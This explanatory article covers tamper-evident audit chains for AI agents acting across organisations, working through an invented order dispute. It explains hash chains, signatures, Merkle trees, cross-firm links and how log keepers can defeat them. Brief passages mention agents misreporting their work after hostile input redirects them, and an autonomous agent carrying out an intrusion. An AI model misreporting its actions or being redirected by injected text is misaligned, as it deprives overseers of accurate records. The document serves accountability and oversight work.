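# Tamper-evident audit chains for AI agents that act across organisations

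## What has to be proved when an agent's work passes through several firms

An audit chain is a sequence of log records in which each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the one before it, so that someone who checks the sequence later can detect changes. Engineers have built such logs for decades, but AI agents give them a new use. When one firm's agent asks another firm's agent to do something, each firm keeps its own log of the exchange and can edit it, and a dispute gives both firms a reason to do so. An audit chain that spans the firms should let an outsider work out what happened without trusting any one of them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes companies in finance, healthcare and corporate IT that already run agents across organisational boundaries without continuous human supervision.

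### An order for 400 units

In an invented case, Buyer needs 400 units of a part. Its agent sends an order to Supplier's agent, which accepts it and books transport with Carrier's agent. Two days later, 4,000 units arrive. Buyer refuses to pay for the extra 3,600 and accuses Supplier of changing the figure. Supplier says the order it received was for 4,000 and blames Buyer. Carrier wants its freight charge and blames Supplier for any mistake, since it moved what Supplier booked. Each firm's log supports that firm's account.

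The dispute may come from an honest mistake. Buyer's language model could have added a zero when it filled in the order, or Supplier's catalogue might count in packs of ten, so that 400 on the order became 4,000 pieces in the warehouse. Someone at Supplier could also have changed a number in the database after hearing about the complaint. Which firm should bear the cost depends on which explanation is true, but the pallets on Buyer's dock look the same in every case.

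A verifier is whoever checks the records afterwards: a customer, an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or a court. In this case the verifier would ask:

- Who asked for what?
- Under what authority? Could Buyer's agent commit the firm to 4,000 units at all?
- What did each agent then do?
- In what order? If Buyer sent a correction, did it arrive before the truck left?
- Is anything missing?

With conventional software, the verifier could often rerun the same input and check the output. This works poorly for AI agents because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. A rerun that yields 400 today is therefore weak evidence of what Buyer's agent originally wrote, and the verifier has to rely mostly on records made at the time.

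### What passes between the firms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and other software carries it out. The model only produces output such as text, so to act it writes a tool call, which contains the name of a function and the values to pass to it. For example, Buyer's agent might call a tool named "place_order" with the quantity set to 400. A hop is one handover of work from one firm's agent to another firm's agent or service. The example has two hops, from Buyer to Supplier and from Supplier to Carrier, and Buyer cannot see the second unless somebody discloses it.

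Two open protocols set the format of such exchanges. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents the first, MCP, as a standard for connecting AI assistants to the systems that hold data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that coordinates the model and opens a separate client for each server, the program that offers the tools. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs. This helps protect privacy, but it also means that Supplier's server receives a quantity without the instruction that led to it. If a Buyer employee typed 400 and the model turned it into 4,000, Buyer would hold all the evidence in a dispute.

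The version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July 2026 makes every request self-contained. Each request carries the client's identity, which in the announcement's example is a program name and version number. This label helps with debugging but proves little about the sender, since any client can send any label, so firms have to authenticate each other by separate means. The same version drops protocol-level sessions. A server that needs to connect one call to an earlier one issues a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back. The protocol therefore gives a verifier no built-in sequence of calls to follow. Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that clients log tool usage for auditing.

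The second protocol is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025. A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, and in practice one server often does both (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A2A defines four main objects. An Agent Card is a file that identifies an agent and describes what it can do and how to reach it. A Task is the unit of work, with an ID, a state and a history. Messages pass between the agents, and an Artifact is what the task produces. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so Buyer gets a card, a task ID and the task's successive states, but learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

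Under A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that serves a task decides which messages stay in the task's history, and messages sent before the task existed may never enter it. In the example, Supplier's agent serves the task, so Supplier decides whether Buyer's message "400, please, not 4,000" stays in a history that both firms may need in a dispute. The specification also defines an optional signature for the Agent Card but none for tasks, messages or artifacts. An agent with a signed card can therefore send an order over A2A without producing a record of the order signed by either firm. Firms can add their own signatures, but they have to agree on how.

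There is also no one system that records the whole path of a request. Ghumare notes in the guide's second part that a request can cross an A2A boundary into an agent that then calls MCP servers through a gateway, and that each layer has its own instrumentation.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same output. Changing 400 to 4,000 in the input gives a new output with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that gives the same output.

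The difficulty of that search depends on who is cheating. Suppose Supplier wants to replace an order whose hash Buyer already holds. It must find another order with the same hash, which takes about 2^256 guesses. A firm that prepares both versions in advance, one to show and one to keep in reserve, needs only about 2^128 guesses, because any two versions with the same hash will do. That is still far beyond any computer.

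"The same input" here means the same bytes. Two programs can write the same order with its fields in a different sequence and get unrelated hashes. The A2A Project therefore requires the signer of an Agent Card to first put the card into a canonical form, with a fixed sequence of fields and no stray spaces.

A hash shows whether content has changed. It does not show who produced the content, since anyone can compute a hash. Digital signatures fill that gap. The signer generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. For a message *m*:

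- signature = Sign(private key, *m*)
- Verify(public key, *m*, signature) = valid or invalid

The check succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. If Buyer signs an order for 400 units, Supplier can store it and show it to anyone, but cannot turn it into a signed order for 4,000. Buyer cannot easily claim later that it ordered 40, unless it can argue that somebody else used its key.

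A public key is only a number, so the verifier needs a reason to believe that it belongs to Buyer. A certificate provides one. It is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given key belongs to a given name. The A2A Project recommends that clients check a server's certificate whenever they connect. That check protects the connection while it is open, but it does not leave either firm with a signed copy of the order to show a court. A certificate also identifies the key's owner without giving any evidence of how that owner behaves. Ghumare makes the same distinction for signed Agent Cards, where a valid signature shows that the card is intact but the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

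### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

An ordinary log is a file or a database table, so an administrator at Supplier who changes 400 to 4,000 in one row may leave no trace. Access controls and backups make this harder, but Supplier runs those too.

Audit chains are tamper-evident, which means they make such a change detectable but don't prevent it. A tamper-proof log would make the change impossible, but no log on a machine that Supplier controls can do that, because Supplier can always overwrite the file or destroy the disk.

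Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small example, Brian Kuan's open-source package, which writes each of an agent's actions as one line in a file, along with the hash of the previous line. If someone edits an old line, the hashes after it stop matching. Anyone can check the file without a key or permission from the firm that produced the log.

An operator, the firm that runs the agent and normally keeps its log, can delete or edit embarrassing records, recompute the chain and end up with a consistent file. Others can detect the change only if someone else already holds an earlier copy of the head, which is the hash of the newest record and commits to everything before it. The article warns about deletion, but it overstates the protection against edits when it says that a chain in the operator's own hands proves nobody altered a record.

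### Five properties

"Can we trust this log?" is really several questions, and a log can pass on one and fail on the next.

| Property | What it means | How it could fail in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The record reads as it did when its keeper wrote it | Supplier changes 400 to 4,000 after the complaint |
| Order | The records stand in the sequence in which events happened | Supplier moves Buyer's correction to a point after the truck left |
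| Attribution | The named party sent the request or did the act | Buyer denies that its agent placed the order |
| Completeness | Every event that the log should cover has a record | Supplier's agent never logs Buyer's correction |
| Truth | The record describes what happened | Carrier's agent logs 400 units while 4,000 go onto the truck |

Cryptography helps most with the first. The last is difficult because Carrier's false entry can still have a correct hash, a valid signature and the right place in the sequence. Those mechanisms operate on whatever the agent wrote, whether or not it is true.

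Attribution is hard because "Buyer's agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running copy, and the authority delegated to it by a person or firm. Many firms cannot tell these apart in their own logs. According to a survey that the report cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. If five purchasing agents share one key, the log can show that the order was placed with Buyer's key, but not which agent placed it.

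It must also be proved that the agent was authorised to act. A delegation token is a signed credential that states what an agent may do, for whom and until when. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each handover should only narrow those permissions, and they found no deployed standard for checking this across several handovers. A verifier who confirms that Supplier's agent booked the freight may still be unable to confirm that anyone had allowed it to book that much.

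Completeness gets harder to prove as the number of actions grows. An autonomous agent carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kuan told Help Net Security that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days and that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Even a perfect integrity check on the retrieved logs would give investigators no information about the rest.

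### Who may be dishonest

Any claim that a log is secure means secure against somebody, so it helps to go through the candidates.

The agent may misreport its work, either by mistake or because hostile text in its input has redirected it. If it writes its own records, the misreport goes into the chain with a valid hash. The agent's operator can do more because it usually controls the machine, the keys and the logging software, so it can edit records, delete them or never create them. The counterparty, the firm on the other side of a hop, can deny that a message arrived or produce a different one. A log keeper, which may be a separate company that hosts records for others, can lose entries or equivocate, which means showing Buyer one history and the auditor another.

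Supplier and Carrier could also collude, rewriting both their logs so that the order and the booking read 4,000 throughout. Buyer would then have only its own log to set against two that match. Matching logs corroborate each other only to the extent that the firms behind them did not coordinate. If every firm that saw an event decides to hide it, their logs will not show it, and the verifier needs outside evidence, such as a weighbridge ticket from the motorway.

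This is also why a log can be good enough for its owner but not for anyone else. Supplier's security manager wants to know whether an intruder or a careless employee has changed the records. A hash chain, with its head copied to a second machine at Supplier, answers that well enough because the manager already trusts Supplier. Buyer wants to know whether Supplier changed the records, and Supplier controls both machines. According to Help Net Security, a witness (a party that stores the head of a log) proves nothing to the operator's customer if the operator runs it. Kuan has a commercial interest in saying so, since he hopes to fund his work with a hosted witness service, and he concedes that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying the tool out. The argument does not depend on his word, however. Buyer can rely only on evidence that Supplier could not have made or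 altered by itself after the complaint, such as an order bearing Buyer's signature or a head that Supplier handed over before the truck left.

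## How a hash-linked log is built, checked and defeated within one firm

Supplier's log matters most in the dispute, because Supplier's agent received Buyer's order and booked the freight. Suppose Supplier keeps this log as an audit chain. The log's value to Buyer depends on what Supplier's software writes into each record and on whether Supplier could have recomputed the hashes after the complaint.

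### What a record contains

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs, arguing that no standard exists. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and the IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission. The August 2026 version requires twelve fields in every record. The table shows their values for the record made when Supplier's agent accepts Buyer's order.

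| Field | What it holds | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | A random identifier for this record | f3a1… |
| timestamp | The time of the event | 2026-09-14, 09:30:00.123 UTC |
| agent_id | A lasting identifier for the agent | urn:agent:supplier-sales |
| agent_version | The version of the agent's software | 2.1.0 |
| session_id | An identifier that all records from one run of work share | 77c0… |
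| action_type | One of seven categories, such as tool call, decision or delegation | decision |
| action_detail | Further fields that depend on the category | type "approve", policy "sales-policy-v7" |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | success |
| trust_level | The strength of the agent's identity check, from L0 (none) to L4 | L2 |
| record_phase | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action | pre_execution |
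| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous record | 0c9d… |
| prev_hash | The hash of the previous record | 9be2… |

The quantity does not appear in the record because Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy. An optional field can hold a hash of the order message instead, while Supplier keeps the message in another system. If someone at Supplier later changes the quantity in the stored message to 4,000, the message will no longer match the hash. If Supplier loses the message, the record shows only that its agent accepted some order.

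An ordinary activity log would also show that the agent accepted an order. A governance record adds the policy that applied, the decision under that policy and any human approval. In Sharif's format, the policy is recorded only as an optional identifier, such as "payment-policy-v3.2" in the draft's example. If Supplier rewrote the policy file after the dispute began but kept its name, the chain would still pass verification.

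The format is less suited to recording approvals. When an agent refers a decision to a person, an escalation record identifies that person or their role. When a person intervenes, an optional field holds their pseudonym, their reason and what the agent would otherwise have done. Neither has an obvious place for ordinary approval, where a manager looks at the order and agrees to it, so firms that want to prove approvals would have to choose their own convention.

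Under the first version of the draft, a firm could conform by logging everything after the event, although such a log gives no evidence that any check took place beforehand. The August version requires the software to record a refused or escalated decision before anything else happens. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the software must also write a record before any action that moves money, changes an outside system or delegates to another agent, and a second record afterwards should point back to the first. However, the "pre_execution" label on a record is still only a claim by the software that wrote it. The supplier's software could book the freight, write the authorisation a minute later with a false label and time, and still produce matching hashes.

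*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that records more of the decision. AgentBound sits between the agent and the outside service and checks each proposed action against three sets of rules: the permissions delegated to the agent, a "constitution" of behavioural rules signed by the agent's owner, and the outside service's description of what the action would do. It applies the strictest verdict, then produces a "governance receipt" listing the action, the version of each set of rules, a hash of the constitution, the separate verdicts and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound countersigns both the receipt and the agent's signature.

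In their example, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits this, but version 3 of the constitution calls for a review, so the final decision is "review" and the receipt lists human approval as an obligation. A verifier can later fetch the rules that the receipt identifies, confirm the constitution's hash and recompute the verdict. This works because the verifier reruns only the rules, which are deterministic, and not the language model. The receipt does not show whether anyone approved the campaign, or who did.

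Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results for AgentBound. They assume that receipts go into an append-only, tamper-evident ledger, but do not build one. AgentBound still needs something like an audit chain to hold its receipts, because a missing receipt cannot be detected from the signed receipt next to it.

### Why every program must produce the same bytes

Like A2A's signed Agent Cards, log records need a canonical form. Sharif's records use JSON, a text format that allows several spellings of the same data:

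```
{"part": "K7", "qty": 400}
{"qty":400.0,"part":"K7"}
```

If Supplier's program wrote the first line and an auditor's program rebuilt it as the second, the hashes would differ and the auditor would wrongly report tampering. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, prevents this by sorting the field names, stripping unnecessary spaces and prescribing one way to write each number and character, so both lines become `{"part":"K7","qty":400}`. Sharif allows no other scheme. Canonical form doesn't settle what the values mean, so the two firms could still disagree about whether "400" counts pieces or packs of ten.

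Developers can also disagree about what to hash. Sato's *GAR for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), another Internet-Draft on agent logs, needed three clarifications after independent testing at an IETF hackathon. Sato had to state the exact chaining formula, require canonical form at one more step and specify that programs combine hashes as raw bytes, not as hexadecimal text. A SHA-256 hash is 32 raw bytes but 64 characters in hexadecimal, so two programs that followed the earlier draft could have computed different hashes from the same log.

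### Building and checking the chain

Let *r_i* be the *i*-th record, canon(*r_i*) its canonical bytes and *H* a hash function such as SHA-256. The symbol || means "followed by". The head after record *i* is

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || canon(r_i))

with a fixed starting value h_0. Since each head goes into the next one, the newest head commits to every record so far. Sharif gets the same effect by storing the previous record's hash inside the next record, where it becomes part of what the software hashes next.

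To check the chain, a verifier:

1. starts with h_0;
2. takes the next record, puts it into canonical form and computes the head from the formula;
3. compares the result with the head stored in the log, and reports a break if they differ;
4. repeats this until the last record;
5. compares the final head with one obtained earlier from outside the log.

Sharif's verification procedure does the equivalent of the first four steps. It also checks, for instance, that timestamps never run backwards and that each record identifies the right predecessor. The log alone is enough for all these checks, but not for the fifth step.

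A toy version shows why the fifth step matters. Its arithmetic is completely insecure, but anyone can follow it with a pocket calculator:

h_i = (31 · h_{i−1} + r_i) mod 997, with h_0 = 0

Here "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. Supplier's log has three records: 50 for the unit price, 400 for the quantity and 12 for the loading bay. After the complaint, someone at Supplier changes the quantity from 400 to 4,000.

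| Record | Original calculation | Head | After the change | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 31 · 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 | 31 · 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 |
| Quantity | 31 · 50 + 400 = 1,950 | 953 | 31 · 50 + 4,000 = 5,550 | 565 |
| Bay | 31 · 953 + 12 = 29,555 | 642 | 31 · 565 + 12 = 17,527 | 578 |

If the forger changes only the quantity, the verifier computes 565, finds 953 in the log and reports a break at the second record. A more careful forger also replaces the second and third heads. The log then contains 50, 565 and 578, which are all correct for the altered records, so the chain is internally valid. Only someone who kept the original final head, 642, can tell that the history has changed, and they can't tell which record changed unless they also kept earlier heads.

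The toy has a second weakness that a real hash function does not have. An order for 1,397 units also gives the head 953, because 1,397 is 400 plus 997. The forger could therefore swap in that figure without changing 642.

A real chain needs little computing time or storage. Sharif estimates that ordinary hardware takes about 0.1 milliseconds to put a record into canonical form and 0.01 milliseconds to hash it. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would fill 10 to 20 megabytes.

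### Merkle trees and short proofs

Suppose Supplier gave Buyer a head before the truck left, and Buyer now wants proof that the record of its order was in the log by then. With a plain chain, Supplier has to hand over that record and every later one up to the head, so that Buyer can recompute the head. Sharif estimates that each record takes at least 500 bytes, so if the record is near the start of a log with a million entries, Supplier would have to send at least about 500 megabytes, much of it about its other customers.

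A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d:

```
          root = H(AB || CD)
          /                \
   AB = H(a || b)    CD = H(c || d)
      /     \           /     \
     a       b         c       d
```

The root, or tree head, serves the same purpose as the head of a chain. Changing any record changes its hash and every value above it, up to the tree head (transparency.dev, *Verifiable data structures*).

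An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. If the order is the second record, Supplier sends Buyer the record along with the hashes a and CD. Buyer hashes the record to get b, combines a and b into AB, combines AB and CD, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The proof contains one hash per level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. For a million records, the proof contains about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes.

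A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains the older one unchanged. Suppose Buyer received the root H(AB || c) when the log had three records, and receives a new root after the fourth is added. Supplier sends AB, c and d. Buyer checks that H(AB || c) matches the old root and that H(AB || H(c || d)) matches the new one. Because both calculations use the same AB and c, Supplier cannot have changed, moved or removed any of the first three records. For a log with a million records, this proof is also about 20 hashes long.

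Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log around these two proofs. They assume that the log keeper is untrusted and that auditors repeatedly challenge it to prove that old events are still present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. They considered earlier cryptographic methods too slow for this. With a plain chain, the work grows in proportion to the number of records, whereas the work for every operation in their "history tree" grows only with the logarithm of that number. According to their slides, their benchmarks reached more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits per second. Hardware has improved since then, so speed is a poor reason to leave the proofs out. However, auditors have to request the proofs and keep the old roots.

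Trees also allow mistakes that chains do not. When a level has an odd number of hashes, a simple program may duplicate the last one to complete the pair. Two different logs, one with records a, b, c and the other with a, b, c, c, then have the same root. Sato's draft had a flaw of this kind, which the later version fixes by using the tree shape from RFC 9162, the specification for public logs of website certificates. The later version also adds one prefix to records and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

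### Keys that keep intruders out

Building a hash chain or tree requires no secret, so an intruder who reaches Supplier's log server can rewrite the log as easily as Supplier can. Secret keys make that harder. The method that needs less computation is an HMAC, a hash computed from the record and a secret key. The software stores this hash, called a tag, beside the record, and a checker with the same key recomputes it. An intruder without the key cannot make a valid tag for an altered record.

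However, anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one. If Supplier gives Buyer the key, either firm could have written any entry, and a court cannot tell which of them did. If Supplier keeps the key to itself, Buyer has to take Supplier's word for the result. For this reason, Yavuz, Ning and Reiter consider logs based on shared keys unsuitable for uses such as public financial auditing. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key can check a signature but not make one. Yavuz and colleagues warn that signatures require a lot of computation on both sides, but that matters less for an agent that makes a few decisions a second. Sharif estimates that each signature takes one to two milliseconds. That is at least a hundred times as long as the hash takes, but an agent usually waits much longer for its language model.

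Both methods fail if the intruder finds the key on the log server. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, limited the damage with keys that change after every record. A MAC, or message authentication code, is the general type of tag to which the HMAC belongs, and *F* is a function that is easy to compute forwards but infeasible to reverse. For each record, the machine:

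- computes tag_i = MAC(k_i, r_i);
- derives the next key, k_{i+1} = F(k_i);
- erases k_i.

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key, from which it can derive all the others. An intruder who breaks in just after record 1,000 finds key 1,001 and can forge every record from 1,001 on. But the intruder cannot work backwards to key 600, and so cannot alter record 600 without detection. Schneier and Kelsey's method also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier records.

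The protection covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey cautioned that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. He also credited Jason Holt with a version based on digital signatures, which he considered far more practical. An intruder can also delete records 701 to 1,000 from the end of the log, and the remaining tags will all be valid. The trusted machine can detect this only if it has information from another source that more records should exist.

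Evolving keys therefore help protect Supplier from an intruder but do little to protect Buyer from Supplier. If Supplier generated the starting key, it can rederive every later key at any time.

### Microsoft's choice

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April, combines several of these methods. It attaches to existing software for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, so a firm can add controls and logging without rewriting its agents.

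Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, a short note on one design decision, gives the reasons for the log's design. The designers wanted to detect any change to an old entry, prove that an entry stood at a given position and let others check the log offline. Logging also had to add less than a millisecond to each decision. They rejected a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, because it would be slow and complicated to run. They chose a SHA-256 chain with no outside anchoring, and acknowledged that it does not protect against someone replacing the whole chain.

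Their objections are convincing against a design in which the agent waits for a blockchain to accept each entry. They are much weaker against anchoring, where the firm sends only its newest head to an outside party, perhaps once an hour, and the agent never waits. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* includes a component for anchoring a summary of each session's file changes, but in the 1.0 draft the function that should send the summaries out only marks them as "local".

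That draft also leaves fields that matter for governance records out of the hash. An entry can contain the policy version, the approver's identity and the hash of the action's arguments, but its own hash covers only nine other values: its identifier, time, event type, agent, action, resource, additional data, outcome and the previous hash. Someone at Supplier could therefore change the approver to a manager who never saw the order, and the chain would still pass verification. Microsoft documents the gap, tells verifiers not to rely on these fields and plans to cover them in version 1.1. A firm on version 1.0 can copy the values into the additional data, which the hash does cover.

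The toolkit's log also includes a Merkle tree with inclusion proofs, but the specification's chapter on the tree defines no consistency proof. For storage on disk, Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* shows how to add an HMAC to each entry with a secret key that the operator chooses. Buyer would need the same key to check those tags, and could then forge them too. The tutorial calls for a "tamper-proof" log, which is a stronger property than the design note claims for the toolkit's log.

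### What passes the check

If someone edits an old record, swaps two records or deletes one from the middle without updating the later hashes, the next stored hash no longer matches and the verifier can locate the change. This is enough to detect accidental damage and careless tampering.

The check does not detect truncation, which is the deletion of records from the end of the log. In the toy example, Supplier can delete the record about the loading bay, which leaves the heads 50 and 953, both still correct. If the last record in the real log was Buyer's correction, "400, please, not 4,000", Supplier could delete it and the shorter chain would still be valid. Sharif's format recommends a closing record that states how many records the session contains. It does not require one because an agent may crash before writing it, in which case monitoring software should add a substitute. Supplier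 can delete the correction, write a new closing record with a lower count and blame a crash if anyone asks about the odd ending.

Sharif divides the log into sessions, and each session starts a new chain with an empty prev_hash, so Supplier can usually delete an entire session without breaking a link. Each session's last record also has no successor to hold its hash, so anyone with access can edit most of it freely unless the record is signed.

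Lawful deletion creates another weakness. When privacy law requires a firm to erase a record, Sharif has the firm replace it with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so that the verifier can accept the break. But no hash in the chain covers the tombstone's own text, so the verifier can see that a record existed but has to trust the operator about what kind of record it was and why it was erased.

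In the most thorough attack, the holder of the keys rewrites the log. Supplier changes the quantity, recomputes every later hash and signs each record again. At Sharif's figure of about two milliseconds per signed record, redoing a million records takes just over half an hour. The rewritten log passes every check that uses only the log and Supplier's public key. These checks also don't detect a record that was never written, because its omission leaves no gap in the hash chain.

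Sharif's main defence is to keep two copies of the log, one for everyday searches and one in storage that accepts new records but no changes. Someone other than the agent's operator should run the second copy, and Sharif suggests a compliance team or an outside auditor. Regular comparisons between the two copies would expose a rewrite. Only the auditor's copy would help Buyer, because Supplier also employs the compliance team.

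## How records are linked when work passes from one firm to another

An outside auditor's copy of Supplier's log would help Buyer, but Buyer can also collect evidence itself while the two firms do business. Supplier can return its newest head with every reply, and Buyer can store it. A cross-link is a hash of one firm's record stored inside another firm's record. The hash usually arrives in a receipt, which is a signed statement by a party that it received, did or logged something.

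Current tools mostly cover only one agent or one firm. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source package that signs each agent's actions and links them in a chain. As of April 2026, the package's developer still planned to add a single chain covering one agent's call to another. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that would make the logs of three organisations consistent, or even give them compatible formats.

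### Both hops, message by message

The following exchange combines elements of several proposals, but no standard prescribes it. The identifiers and amounts are invented. B41 stands for the head of Buyer's log after its 41st record, S88 for the head of Supplier's log after its 88th, and C17 for the head of Carrier's log after its 17th.

1. Buyer's agent writes record 41, which states that it is ordering from Supplier and contains a hash of the order for 400 units. The head of Buyer's log is now B41.
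2. Buyer's agent sends Supplier's agent a signed message with the order, a delegation token, the case identifier "case 7" and B41.
3. Supplier's software checks the signature, and checks that the token is still valid and covers 400 units. It then writes record 88, which contains the decision to accept, the case identifier, hashes of the order and the token, and B41.
4. Supplier returns a signed receipt with S88. It also encloses record 88 and the previous head, S87, so that Buyer can compute S88 itself and see that B41 went into it.
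5. Buyer's software makes these checks, compares the hash of the order with its own and stores the receipt in record 42.

Each log now contains a head from the other. The second hop follows the same pattern: Supplier's agent writes record 89 and sends Carrier's agent a booking for 400 units, a narrower token, the same case identifier and S89. Carrier checks them, writes record 17, which includes S89, and returns a receipt with C17, which Supplier stores in record 90. Buyer takes no part in this hop, so it depends on Supplier to forward Carrier's receipt. If Supplier does so, Buyer stores C17 in record 43 and holds heads from both Supplier and Carrier before the truck leaves.

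When 4,000 units arrive, the verifier asks for the messages in case 7 and checks them against the hashes. If the order is for 400 and the booking is for 4,000, the figure changed inside Supplier. If the order is already for 4,000, Buyer sent it that way. If both are for 400, the mistake probably happened in the warehouse or on the truck.

Supplier can no longer change record 88 without detection, because Buyer holds Supplier's signature on S88. Supplier can still alter, undetected, anything it wrote after the last head it shared. It can also refuse to return a receipt, which leaves Buyer with only its own record of sending the order.

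### Order without a shared clock

Each firm sets its own clock, so timestamps from different logs may disagree. Cross-links give an order that does not depend on them. Supplier needed B41 to compute S88, and nobody can guess a 256-bit value in advance, so Buyer's record 41 existed before Supplier's record 88. For the same reason, Supplier's record 88 existed before Buyer's record 42:

B41 → S88 → B42

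Supplier's acceptance therefore falls between records 41 and 42 of Buyer's log, whatever time Supplier wrote on it.

The same reasoning can help show whether Buyer's correction arrived before the truck left. Suppose the correction is Buyer's record 44 (B44). If a path of links leads from B44 through Supplier's log to Carrier's departure record, Supplier had received B44 before Carrier wrote that record. If a path leads from the departure record to B44, the correction came too late. If neither path exists, the hashes don't establish the order. The hashes also show only the order of the records, not of the events themselves. If the truck leaves at 10:00 but Carrier logs the departure at 11:00, a correction that Supplier receives at 10:30 can appear to have come in time.

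The idea goes back to *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002), which presents a way for services that do not trust one another to establish the order of events in their histories. In the paper's motivating example, the US securities regulator accuses an accountant of using outdated figures, and the client that supplied them may have erased its own records. The accountant needs evidence, independent of the client, of what she received.

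In their design, each service keeps a hash chain of its successive states. At intervals it sends its newest head, signed, to every other service, and proves that this head continues from the last one it sent. The recipient stores the head in an archive and includes the archive in its own chain:

T_{i+1} = h(i || T_i || h(f(S_i) || g(E_i)))

Here T_i is the service's head at step *i*, S_i is its own state, E_i is its archive of other services' heads, *h* is a hash function, and *f* and *g* reduce the state and the archive to hashes. The recipient returns a receipt proving that it stored the head it received in the latest version of its archive and used that version to compute its own next head.

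A service can then place another service's event only within an interval on its own timeline. In one example, step 2 at service B falls somewhere between steps 1 and 5 at service A. More frequent exchanges narrow the interval but require more computing. With an exchange every ten minutes among several hundred services, the prototype used roughly 2 to 8% of the capacity of an ordinary server of the time.

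Buyer, Supplier and Carrier exchange heads only when they trade, so a week without trade could leave a week-long gap between exchanges. They could easily add a scheduled exchange, since there are only three of them. Cross-links also preserve evidence if a firm disappears. If Carrier goes bankrupt and its servers are gone, anyone with a copy of its record 17 and the head before it can still check them against C17 in the other two logs. Maniatis and Baker acknowledged that a dishonest service could keep two timelines and send a different one to each partner.

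### Parallel tasks turn the chain into a graph

Agents often split a job. After accepting the order, Supplier's agent might ask Carrier for a truck and, at the same time, ask a warehouse agent to pick the goods. It releases the shipment only when both have answered.

```
                  +--> book truck (Carrier) -----+
 accept order ----+                              +----> release shipment
                  +--> pick goods (warehouse) ---+
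```

The release record contains the hashes of both answers, so it has two parents. The records now form a directed acyclic graph, in which every link has a direction and no path leads back to its start. A loop is impossible in practice because a record cannot contain the hash of a record that does not exist yet.

The supplier's log is still a single sequence, so one of the two answers has to come first, but this order does not mean that the second answer depended on the first. The extra links record which results the agent had when it released the shipment, and a verifier has to follow both branches to check the release.

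### Three ways to keep the linked records

The example uses one log per firm with cross-links. Two other layouts are possible.

In a travelling chain, the record moves with the work and each firm adds a signed block. *HDP* (2026) proposes a chain of this kind that records which person authorised a task and how the task passed from agent to agent, but does not claim to enforce any permissions. With a shared log, all three firms write to the same log. One firm, an outside company or a group of firms can run it.

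| Layout | Who can read it | Who can block it | Who can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One travelling chain | Every firm that receives it, including the earlier blocks unless someone encrypts them | Any firm that holds it can fail to pass it on | Nobody can alter a block without its signer's key, but a firm with an earlier copy can present that copy and leave out later blocks |
| One log per firm, with cross-links | Each firm reads its own log and whatever the others send it | Each firm can omit a record, refuse a receipt or withhold its log from the verifier | Each firm can rewrite its own log, but the change is detectable if another firm holds and discloses a later head |
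| One shared log | Every participant, unless the firms encrypt the records | Whoever runs the log can reject or delay entries | Whoever runs the log, unless others hold its heads; if several firms run it, enough of them acting together |

A travelling chain lets Carrier check the whole history without contacting Buyer, but Carrier may also learn how much Buyer was willing to pay. Parallel tasks are harder to handle because each branch takes its own copy of the chain, and a simple chain can't merge the copies.

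A shared log puts all records in one order, which saves the verifier much of the work of comparing logs. But the firms first have to agree on who runs it. If Supplier ran it, Buyer would again have to trust Supplier. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes this problem for append-only logs inside the operator's own systems. Supplier might also show Buyer and Carrier different histories.

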